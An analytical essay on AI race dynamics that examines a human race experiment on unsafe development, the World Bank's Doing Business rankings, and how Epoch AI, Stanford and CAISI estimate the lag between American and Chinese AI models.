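Methods also spread through published research and through staff who change jobs. This keeps followers close, but copying alone can't put them ahead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 model of how long a leading country could safely hold back, followers erase a lead faster when they depend less on the spread of the leader's advances.

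Emery and colleagues relate decisiveness to how AI progresses. If progress comes from running known methods on more computing power, the developer with the most computing power can be fairly sure of winning. If it depends on finding a new algorithm, a weaker developer may find it first.

The main argument for high decisiveness is that AI could speed up AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that once AI systems do most of this research, any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes impossible to overcome. But the gap in capability can grow while the time lag stays the same. If two developers follow the same accelerating path a month apart, the difference between their systems widens every week, though the second still reaches each level one month after the first. That month would be decisive only if the leader could use it to stop the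 follower or lengthen the lag.

Research won't necessarily accelerate in this way. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), it will do so only if each improvement raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Delays between research and deployment affect whether that happens, as do links between developers, which could pass one developer's gains to another.

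Rivals' behaviour depends more on what they believe about decisiveness than on its true value. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging those beliefs by how confidently people predict progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the American and British governments were far more confident that a bomb was possible. A similar study of AI could compare what developers say about their forecasts with how much safety work they do.

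Estimating decisiveness itself would require a record of who was ahead at various dates, by how much, and who reached the next important milestone first. Suppose developers with a three-month lead got there first 73% of the time. In the logistic formula, that means md = 1. Finding m also requires knowing how much time a developer could save by abandoning all its precautions, because the model uses that time as the unit for d. If the saving is six months, a three-month lead is a d of 0.5 and m is 2. If it is a year, d is 0.25 and m is 4. With e = 1, a tie carries no risk of disaster when m is 2 and a 50% risk when m is 4.

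## How people and governments respond to being behind

Race models disagree about what a laggard will do, but experiments and governments' responses to public rankings can provide evidence. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran an online race experiment with paid volunteers and published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. For more than a decade, the World Bank publicly ranked countries by how easy they made it to run a business.

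### A race for two pounds

Altogether 340 people finished the experiment, nearly half of them from South Africa. They played in pairs, each running a company in a race for "technological supremacy."

In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. It earned 2.4 units if the rival played Safe and 2 if the rival played Unsafe, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6 in the same cases. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a typical game lasted about nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who were level split the prize.

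A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of a disaster that wiped out all their earnings from the race. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk. Losers faced no such risk, and a player's Unsafe choices could not cause a disaster for the other player.

The table gives the units each player could expect from some simple strategies, and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on:

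| Highest risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

In the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe would have earned about eight times as much as two who always chose Unsafe, yet participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. This may be partly because a single Unsafe move is enough to beat an opponent who always chooses Safe. In a nine-round game, that move carries only a 10% risk of losing everything and raises expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. The 2013 race model has the same feature.

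### Behind, level and ahead

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Raising the highest risk from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference, and a player's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict Unsafe choices. Their finding about position came from a later search for other patterns, so it still needs to be tested in new experiments.

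The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. If a player who had just chosen Safe had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next when the rival had also chosen Safe, that chance would be about 65% when the rival had chosen Unsafe, according to the main analysis. A second analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, puts it at about 57%, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance.

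Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, according to Fernández Domingos and Han. Their regression gives a less tidy picture. The next table converts its coefficients into chances of choosing Unsafe, setting the chance for level players at 50% in every row to make the rows easy to compare. (A step is the distance a player gains by choosing Unsafe twice while the rival chooses Safe twice.)

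| Moves in the last round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 46% | 50% | 54% |
| Both Unsafe | 45% | 50% | 55% |

Only the top row gives the paper's title much support, and that result is statistically significant only if the analysis accounts for each player's first move. In the bottom two rows, the players who are ahead are the reckless ones. People who like playing Unsafe get ahead by doing so and then keep playing it, so these rows aren't evidence that leading makes people reckless.

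In the experiment, each Safe move advances a player one step and each Unsafe move one and a half, so the gap between two players is half a step for every extra Unsafe move the leader has made. Because a player can be behind only if the rival has taken more risks, it is hard to tell whether someone who responds by playing Unsafe is trying to catch up or reacting to the rival's recklessness. The experiment had no players who were behind for other reasons, as a company with fewer chips would be.

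Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which simulated players copy the strategies that earn the most. Two of its four strategies are always Safe and always Unsafe. The others copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and one with Unsafe. When the highest risk is 10%, always Unsafe does best. At 60% the copier that starts with Unsafe takes over, and at 90% the one that starts with Safe. (Against a constantly Unsafe rival, this last strategy stays half a step behind for the whole race, so it never wins and never faces the risk.)

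The model roughly reproduces the differences between the three groups when it includes a lot of random behaviour. But none of its strategies depends on who is ahead, so this fit is not evidence that being behind makes people reckless.

### The missing treatment

Players in every group could see both sides' moves, earnings, risk and progress. The groups differed only in the highest risk. We can therefore learn something from the experiment about how people behave when they know where they stand, but not about how knowing this changes their behavior.

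Measuring the effect of showing players the standings would take a group who played the same game without seeing them. Suppose that group chose Unsafe 60% of the time, while players who saw the standings chose it 65% of the time when behind and 50% when ahead. Falling behind would then make people more reckless, as the title says, but showing them the standings would lower the average to 57.5%.

Besides hiding the progress bar, the experimenters would have to hide earnings until the end, because a player who chose Safe and earned 0.6 units instead of 1 could work out that the rival had chosen Unsafe. They could also give one randomly chosen player in each pair a head start and tell only half the pairs about it. Players would then be behind because of bad luck instead of a rival's recklessness, and comparing the informed and uninformed pairs would show the effect of the information.

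### A league table for governments

In 2002, the World Bank began publishing data online on how long it took and how much it cost to start a business in different countries. It first ranked all the countries in 2006. In a 2005 paper, its staff had already explained the appeal of a single rank: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win."

Governments did respond to the World Bank's Doing Business rankings. Azerbaijan's president called his country's rank "unacceptable" and sent officials to consult the Bank. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, lists national targets, including the top 40 for Indonesia and the top 20 for Russia. But politicians announce targets for many reasons, and governments were already reducing bureaucracy before anyone ranked them.

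*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) compared 134 countries before and after 2006 to separate the ranking's effect from that trend. It measured how hard it was to start a business by the number of procedures, the days required, the cost, and the minimum capital. All four were lower after 2006 than the countries' earlier figures and economic conditions would predict. Once the analysis also allowed for a steady downward trend, only two effects remained, and both were statistically weak. Costs were about 5% lower than expected in the first year, and the number of procedures was about 2% lower.

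Each year's figure depends on the previous year's, so these effects would grow over time, to about 15% and 9%. A country that required ten procedures would eventually have removed about one because of the ranking. Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest.

This test is closer than the race experiment to the question of publishing AI estimates, because much of the underlying data was already public when the Bank began ranking countries in 2006. But it has a similar weakness. The Bank ranked every country at once, which left no unranked countries for comparison, so any other worldwide change in 2006 could have produced the same result.

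Doshi and colleagues tested how a country's rank for ease of doing business affects investors. They asked 150 American investment professionals to rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to recommend investing in an unnamed country. Everyone read the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. Some also read that the country ranked 30th, some read that it ranked 130th, and a comparison group read nothing about its rank.

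The investors who saw a rank of 30 scored the country 1.1 points higher than those who saw 130. Those who saw no rank were almost as favourable as those who saw 30. Being ranked 130th did the country harm, in other words, while being ranked 30th did it little good. (The harm shrinks to 0.6 points, and becomes statistically weak, after an adjustment for differences between the investors.)

A further experiment, by Doshi and colleagues, comes closest to showing a push to catch up. They told Indian citizens that India ranked 130th and varied only what they said about China. People who read that China ranked high attached more importance to India's rank and gave a better business climate higher priority, so the difference came from learning that a rival was doing well. However, the experiment measured only opinions, and participants did not have to pay for anything.

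### Better rules or a better rank

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, set out to raise the country from about 130th to 50th in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, and later to 30th. Officials drew up 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost exactly. The government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one, and India later climbed thirty places in a single year.

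An entrepreneur who can register a company in a day is better off, whatever the government's motive for the reform. But more than 50 countries had committees that used the World Bank's indicators to plan reforms, and these countries learned to choose reforms that counted toward their ranking. Each reform moved them up about one place on average, compared with about half a place for countries without a committee. More motivated governments may have been more likely to set up committees, so the committees may not explain the whole difference.

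Doshi and colleagues used several methods to look for gaming and found no systematic evidence of it, but they didn't assess whether the reforms were any good. They cite a 2011 comparison of the Bank's indicators with surveys of firms, which found that the formal rules had little to do with what firms experienced. Some firms in low-ranked countries got building permits faster than firms in higher-ranked countries. Governments seem to have changed the laws that the Bank measured, but it is much less clear that they changed how business worked.

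The Bank also measured regulation by its burden on a company and ignored most of its benefits to everyone else. After trade unions and the International Labour Organization objected that this neglected workers, the Bank removed its labour measures from the index. An AI ranking that counts only capability has a similar gap, because a government cannot move up it by paying for safety tests.

### The altered data

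In June 2020, World Bank staff reported irregularities in the data for two of the annual reports. The Bank paused the next report and ordered audits. According to BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*, the corrected results moved China from 78th to 85th in the 2018 report. The 2020 report had wrongly listed Saudi Arabia as the country that improved most and left Azerbaijan out of the ten that improved most.

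The Bank then hired outside lawyers to find out how this had happened. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reported their findings in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. According to niepelt.ch's summary, *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, they found attempts to raise China's rank in the days before publication, for example by including data for Hong Kong. The lawyers alleged that when these attempts failed, Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, became directly involved, and the Bank changed three of China's indicators. Georgieva, who was running the International Monetary Fund by the time the report came out, rejected its findings about her role. The World Bank (2021) ended the ranking in September 2021.

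Even when no data was falsified, a country's rank could change a lot for reasons unrelated to its laws. Chile's rank fell while Michelle Bachelet was president, rose under her conservative successor and fell again when she returned. Its laws had hardly changed, and Oakland Institute's *Chart of the Week #3* attributes the swings to changes in the World Bank's method. Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile.

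The ranked countries could put pressure on the organisation that produced the ranking because they were its members. Publishers of AI estimates are open to the same kind of pressure if they depend on a ranked company or government for money or access to models. Governments have more reason to interfere with a ranking the more seriously they take it.

### From volunteers and ministries to AI developers

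The size of the effects in the race experiment is not a good guide to their size among AI companies. The volunteers were competing for £2, and they had no customers, regulators or safety staff to restrain them. On the other hand, a reckless volunteer could lose only their own earnings, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on other people. That could make a company less careful than the volunteers.

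The finding about the rival's last move seems more likely to apply to AI developers than the finding about position, because it is stronger and because people respond in kind in many other repeated games. If developers do the same, what they learn about each other's precautions matters more than what they learn about each other's scores. News that the leader had skipped its safety tests might do more damage than news that it was three months ahead, and news that it had delayed a release to finish them might do some good. Estimates of who is ahead usually don't include this information about precautions.

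Evidence from the World Bank's business ranking is more relevant to governments than to companies. It makes a catch-up push more believable, because heads of state set targets by rank and reorganised their ministries to reach them. But a government can shorten a registration procedure by decree, and it can't fix a shortage of chips or researchers that way, so a poor rank in AI might lead to speeches and little else. Or it might lead to far more spending than a poor business ranking ever did, if ministers believe that national security depends on the result.

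The Indian experiment would be easy to adapt to this question. Some legislators could read that their country's main rival in AI was one month behind, others that it was a year behind, and a third group could read no figure. All of them would then divide a fixed budget between new data centres and safety testing. The third group would provide the comparison that the race experiment lacked.

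## Epoch AI's seven-month estimate

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate covers models released up to December 2025 and is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

### One scale for many benchmarks

It is hard to track who is ahead in AI over three years with a single benchmark, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly and evaluators move on to harder tests that the older models never took. The index handles this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together.

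Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI separates these two models better, but it is less useful for models far above or below its difficulty because they all score close to 100% or 0%.

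The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. On the easy benchmark, an old model scores 50% and a newer model scores 88%, which puts the newer model 20 points above the old one. On the hard benchmark, the newer model scores 50% and the newest model, which took only that test, scores 88%. That puts the newest model 20 points above the newer one and 40 points above the old one. In practice the slopes are unknown too, and the computer estimates everything at once.

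Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Only differences between scores mean anything, and even those depend on the formula. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This is a fair objection to a gap measured in points, but it matters much less for a lag in months, which depends almost entirely on the order of the scores and the release dates.

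A more serious problem for the lag estimate is that developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the true gap is wider than the published one. There is also a possible conflict of interest. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and Epoch AI discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models are in the index, funded that work and had researchers take part in it.

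### From scores to months

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model released so far and finds the last leading American model that scored the same or lower. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag is the time since the American model's release.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that came out in January 2025, makes a good example:

| Model | Release date | Score | Confidence interval |
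|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | 136.4 | 131.1 to 138.0 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 | 140.0 to 143.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 | 136.9 to 141.2 |

R1 beat o1-mini but not o1, so the count starts on 12 September and gives 4.3 months. Counting from the release of o1 instead would give 1.1 months, and assuming steady American progress between the two releases would give 2.7. (Epoch AI's description could also mean counting from the last day on which o1-mini led, but that would make R1's lag about one month, which is below the reported minimum.)

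The scores' confidence intervals make the lag even less certain. If R1's true score was 141 and o1's was 141.5, the two were nearly equal and the lag was 1.1 months. If R1's true score was at the bottom of its interval and o1-mini's was at the top, R1 had not yet matched o1-mini, and the lag would have to be counted from an earlier American model, making it at least seven months. Neither case is likely, because each needs two errors in opposite directions.

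The lag grows by one day each day between Chinese releases. It was 4.3 months when DeepSeek released R1 and had grown to 8.4 by late May 2025, when an updated R1 scored about as well as o1 and cut the lag to 5.3. The seven-month average includes all the days between releases, so it is longer than the lag on the day a strong Chinese model comes out. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

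### Seven months or four

Epoch AI also estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models in the earlier estimate were open-weight, so a reader who sees both figures might conclude that China has almost halved the gap.

Epoch AI reports a lag of four months and an average difference of 8 points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. At that pace, 8 points amounts to a lag about twice as long as the one Epoch AI reports.

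A better check is to use the same rule for both periods. Epoch AI has published scores as of 1 September 2026, which make it possible to extend the US–China estimate. These are the lags on the days when several leading Chinese models came out:

| Chinese model | Release | Score | American model it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 |
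| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | GPT-5 Pro | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.3 |

The lag, averaged over every day from January to August 2026, was a little over seven months, about the same as before. Most of the difference between the seven-month and four-month estimates therefore seems to come from their different ways of counting.

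The lag on release days fell during 2026, from 7.6 months to 5.3, but some of that drop may be noise. The interval for the score of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the American scores are exactly right, its lag could be from 4.4 to 7.1 months.

A general lag can also be the wrong figure to use for a particular decision. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model was about as good at cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. Someone who maintains hospital software should plan around that figure instead of the general four-month lag.

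### The November 2026 revision

Epoch AI used to estimate the uncertainty in its scores by recalculating the index on hundreds of resampled versions of the data. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) replaced this with a Bayesian method, which they consider better justified. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the report to 4 November 2026.

The new method first allows a wide range of values for every capability, difficulty and slope. It then draws thousands of complete sets of values, favouring those that fit the benchmark results. A model's published score is the average of its capability values across these sets, and its interval covers the middle 90% of those values. The method assumes nothing about a model's developer, release date or computing power.

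An analyst can use these sets to estimate the probability that one model is better than another, by counting the sets in which it scores higher. Checking whether the two models' intervals overlap doesn't give this probability, because the errors in their estimates are often shared. If a benchmark turns out to be easier than it seemed, the estimates for every model tested on it may fall together. An analyst could also calculate the lag in each set and report the middle 90% of the results as an interval, which would show readers how uncertain the seven-month estimate is.

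In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) criticizes how the revision treats perfect scores. In the formula, no finite capability gives an expected score of 100%, so Epoch AI changes perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting the index. The choice of 99.9% can affect the results. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model expected to score 99.9% is 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a model expected to score 99% is only 46 points above it. The full method also allows for noise and uses other benchmarks, which should reduce the effect. But strong models get the most perfect scores, so any distortion is likely to be largest near the frontier, where it affects the estimated lead.

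Scores also change when Epoch AI adds ordinary data, because it estimates them all together. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained almost two points between the December 2025 and September 2026 tables, which is about seven weeks of progress at the leader's recent pace of 14 points a year. So it would be wrong to subtract Kimi K3's 157 in the September table from the 174 that Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 in November, because the two scores come from different versions of the index.

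### From measurement to forecast

Any date projected from these figures for China taking the lead depends on the starting point. In the September 2026 scores, the best American model was 6.9 points ahead when Kimi K2.5 came out in January and 5.2 points ahead when Kimi K3 came out in July. If the gap kept closing at that rate, it would reach zero around December 2027. But the gap was only 4.2 points when Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025. Measured from that date, the gap is growing, and if that trend continued, China would never catch up.

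A forecast needs an explanation of what causes the gap. Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) starts with computing power, on which Anthropic spent more than ten times as much in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the computing power might keep up.

The first is to find better methods faster. A shortage of chips encourages efficiency, and DeepSeek has produced notable innovations. But testing new methods takes a lot of computing power, and the richer companies pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

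Companies that are behind can also copy the leaders. Once one company shows that something is possible, others try to repeat it. For example, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy too, especially from open-weight models, and even a developer that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it.

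The essay finds the third way, training a model on the output of a stronger one, the most promising. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. It may reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and the resulting models can do well on benchmarks without being as good in general. A leading developer can also prevent it by not releasing its best models.

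The essay concludes that developers with a tenth of the computing power probably can't make up the whole difference. It says the gap between the United States and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production, and that the outcome after that is much less certain. Later figures support the premise about computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

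The forecast is hard to check because "narrow much" could mean several things. A testable version would specify the measure, the period and the threshold, for example that the average lag in 2028, calculated by the same rule as the seven-month estimate, will be at least five months.

A forecast of when a Chinese developer will lead needs additional rules. They must specify whether a higher central score is enough or the new model must be ahead with, say, 90% probability, how long the lead has to last, and what happens if Epoch AI later revises the scores. A Chinese model half a point above the best American one would lead on central scores but be level under Epoch AI's one-point tolerance. Unreleased models can't count, because the index doesn't include them. Forecasters who expect the same events could therefore give dates a year apart if they use different rules.

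### The dispute over publishing trends

Critics worried about Epoch AI's publications before the index existed. When the organisation introduced itself in 2022, its best-known work was a study of how fast the computing power used to train AI was growing. One reader wrote that such work could be very valuable but also make people more enthusiastic about building larger models. The reader noted that *The Economist* had shown the study's results in an article headed "The blessings of scale".

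Epoch AI's staff replied with their publication policy. Anyone on staff could object to a planned paper or post, and the team would discuss it. If they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefit, they wouldn't publish. If they couldn't agree, they would ask trusted partners for advice. They shared some unpublished work privately.

When asked how often this had mattered, Epoch's staff recalled three long discussions about particular publications, none of which led to a substantial change. But on at least three other occasions they dropped a project or cut information from an article, partly to avoid drawing attention to a topic, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Outsiders can't judge those decisions, because the staff could hardly explain them without drawing attention to the same topics.

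The staff also defended openness. They thought that discussing scaling was unlikely to make large companies invest much more, because these companies already had huge incentives to do so. They also thought that people working on AI safety had become too secretive. The argument about investment is reasonable for a study of computing trends, because a company that trains large models knows the benefits of making them larger. It is weaker for the seven-month lag, which ministers who control budgets may not know about.

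Reviewing each publication also works better for an essay than for an index. Once an index's scores are public, anyone can use them and the models' release dates to work out the lag. If Epoch AI stopped publishing the seven-month figure but kept publishing the scores and release dates, the figure would only become less prominent.

### Absolute and relative capability

Paul Christiano made a broader case for openness in a 2023 essay, written while he ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. He argued that sharing information about what language models can and can't do reduces risk overall, even if it also attracts investment. His essay was mainly about agents, which are language models set up to carry out multi-step tasks.

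He gave several reasons. Developers and governments that understand what AI can do are better placed to respond to its dangers. People can follow agents that work through steps written in ordinary language more easily than a single opaque system. And if developers neglect agents now, the easy improvements will still be available when investment rises and the underlying models are more powerful, so progress would then come in a sudden jump.

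The main objection is that more investment brings dangerous systems sooner and leaves less time to make them safe. Better understanding helps only if people act on it, which is less certain than investors acting on good news. Christiano accepted that investment might rise but expected the benefits to outweigh the harm.

Both sides were arguing about what the best models can do, so only part of Christiano's case applies to estimates of who is ahead. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can help someone attack a hospital needs to test that model. Knowing that its developer is seven months ahead adds nothing to the test, but it helps the regulator estimate how soon other developers will have the same ability. Christiano's point about sudden jumps is about when progress happens, so it isn't relevant to whether to publish who is ahead.

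The objection about investment also changes. News that AI can do something valuable gives every developer a reason to spend more, but a report that a rival is ahead can prompt a push to catch up even if nobody's opinion of AI's value has changed. The reply that companies already have huge incentives doesn't fully answer the objection, because a government that ignored the commercial rewards may still respond to a rival's lead. However, good news about AI rarely persuades anyone to spend less, while a report of a wide gap might, as in the patent-race models where a distant follower gives up.

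## Stanford's 2.7% and the US government's eight months

In April 2026, Stanford wrote that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI models had "effectively closed." On 1 May, the US government's CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. Both did their arithmetic correctly, but they tested different models in different ways, and Stanford reported its gap as a percentage (2.7%) of a number that has no natural zero. Stanford's gap is equivalent to about five months.

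### Where the 2.7% comes from

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* takes its comparison from Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, in which only the differences between models are meaningful. In March 2026, the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

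A model that leads by d points should win a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With a 39-point lead, the American model would be preferred about 56 times if visitors compared the two models a hundred times, and the Chinese one about 44 (counting a tie as half a win for each).

The 2.7% has no such meaning, because whoever sets up an Elo scale chooses where it starts. Arena could add or subtract the same number from every rating without changing any prediction about who wins:

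| Change to every rating | American model | Chinese model | Gap in percent | American share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,400 | 103 | 64 | 61% | 56% |

Temperatures have the same problem. A day at 20°C looks twice as warm as a day at 10°C, but in Fahrenheit those temperatures are 68° and 50°. Stanford also gives the lead of closed models over open-weight ones as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. The gap is 49 points in both cases, which is 3.3% of the leader's rating and 3.4% of the follower's.

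It is more useful to compare the gap with how far ratings move in a year. In February 2025 the top American model was OpenAI's o1, with 1,405 points. Over the next 13 months the top American rating rose by 98 points, or 7%. Anyone who thinks 2.7% is next to nothing would have to say that American AI hardly improved in that time either. At that pace, 39 points is about five months of progress. (This assumes that progress was steady and that Arena's scale stayed stable, so it could easily be off by a month or two.)

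The gap has closed a long way since 2023. Rogelberg (2026), in Fortune's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reported that in May 2023 the leading American model had more than 1,300 points and the leading Chinese model fewer than 1,000. A lead of 300 points means winning about 85% of comparisons. But the gap narrowed mostly before February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind o1. By March 2026 it had grown to 39 points, with some ups and downs.

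Arena's votes are also an imprecise way to compare the strongest models. Someone who asks for a recipe or a birthday poem may get two good answers and then vote on taste. By the formula above, Opus 4.6 should beat o1 only 64% of the time, although it is more than a year newer and can do many things that o1 couldn't. Stanford used ratings that Arena had adjusted for style, which should stop answers from winning because they are longer or better formatted, but no adjustment can show which model is more capable when the question is easy enough for both to answer well.

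Stanford has its own doubts about Arena. Its chapter cites a 2025 analysis in which Singh and colleagues argued that developers could test or swap versions of a model outside the public record, and showed that training on Arena-style data improves results on Arena-type tests. Both American and Chinese developers can do this, so it is unclear whether this widens or narrows the gap.

### How CAISI reached eight months

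CAISI gives models tasks and records whether they solve them. It then applies a simpler version of Epoch AI's formula, in which every task has a slope of 1 and tasks differ only in difficulty. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

The odds of solving a task are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which here equals exp(C − D), where C is the model's capability and D is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, D cancels out, so the ratio of their odds is the same for every task. On CAISI's scale, 400 points means ten times the odds. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Since 10^(460/400) is about 14, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any task. On tasks that DeepSeek solves 10% of the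 time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time, and on tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

For comparison with Arena's 56%, the formula implies that when exactly one of the two models solves a task, that model is GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time, whatever the task's difficulty.

Some of the difference between 93% and 56% comes from the dates. Stanford's data ended in March, before GPT-5.5 came out. CAISI gave Claude Opus 4.6, the American leader in Stanford's comparison, a score of 999, which is 199 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. With that lead, the same calculation gives 76% instead of 93%.

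The two estimates also use different Chinese models. Stanford gives 1,454 as the highest rating of any open-weight model, so Dola-Seed, with 1,464, must be closed. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM all cover open-weight models. If a closed Chinese model was stronger than DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, eight months overstates how far behind China was.

CAISI turns scores into months by fitting a straight line to each country's leading models over time. The American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. Matching individual models gives the same answer, because DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The lag from matching doesn't depend on how good GPT-5.5 is, so a new American model can add hundreds of points to the score gap without changing this lag.

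The estimate draws on 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and, within a domain, to each benchmark. In the results CAISI lists for DeepSeek V4 Pro, mathematics has three benchmarks and abstract reasoning has one, so the abstract reasoning benchmark counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together.

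CAISI's 95% interval for DeepSeek's score is plus or minus 28 points. If GPT-5's score is also about 800, the American frontier rose by around 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress. But the interval covers only chance variation in the results on these benchmarks. Choosing other benchmarks can change the estimated gap by months.

### DeepSeek's two months

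The two-month lag in DeepSeek's own results comes from a comparison with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI's own results for Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro show how the choice of tests makes the difference:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 63% | 46% | −17 |
| PortBench (software) | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 46% | 32% | −14 |
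| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94% | 96% | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% | +5 |

DeepSeek's report left out the first three benchmarks. V4 Pro is on average 16 points behind Opus 4.6 on those three and slightly ahead on the other six, so an analyst who used only the six would also have arrived at about two months.

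The gap also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. If all nine count equally, DeepSeek is about 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on average. If the five domains count equally, it is nearly 8 points behind, because the three mathematics tests, on which it does well, then make up one-fifth of the average instead of one-third.

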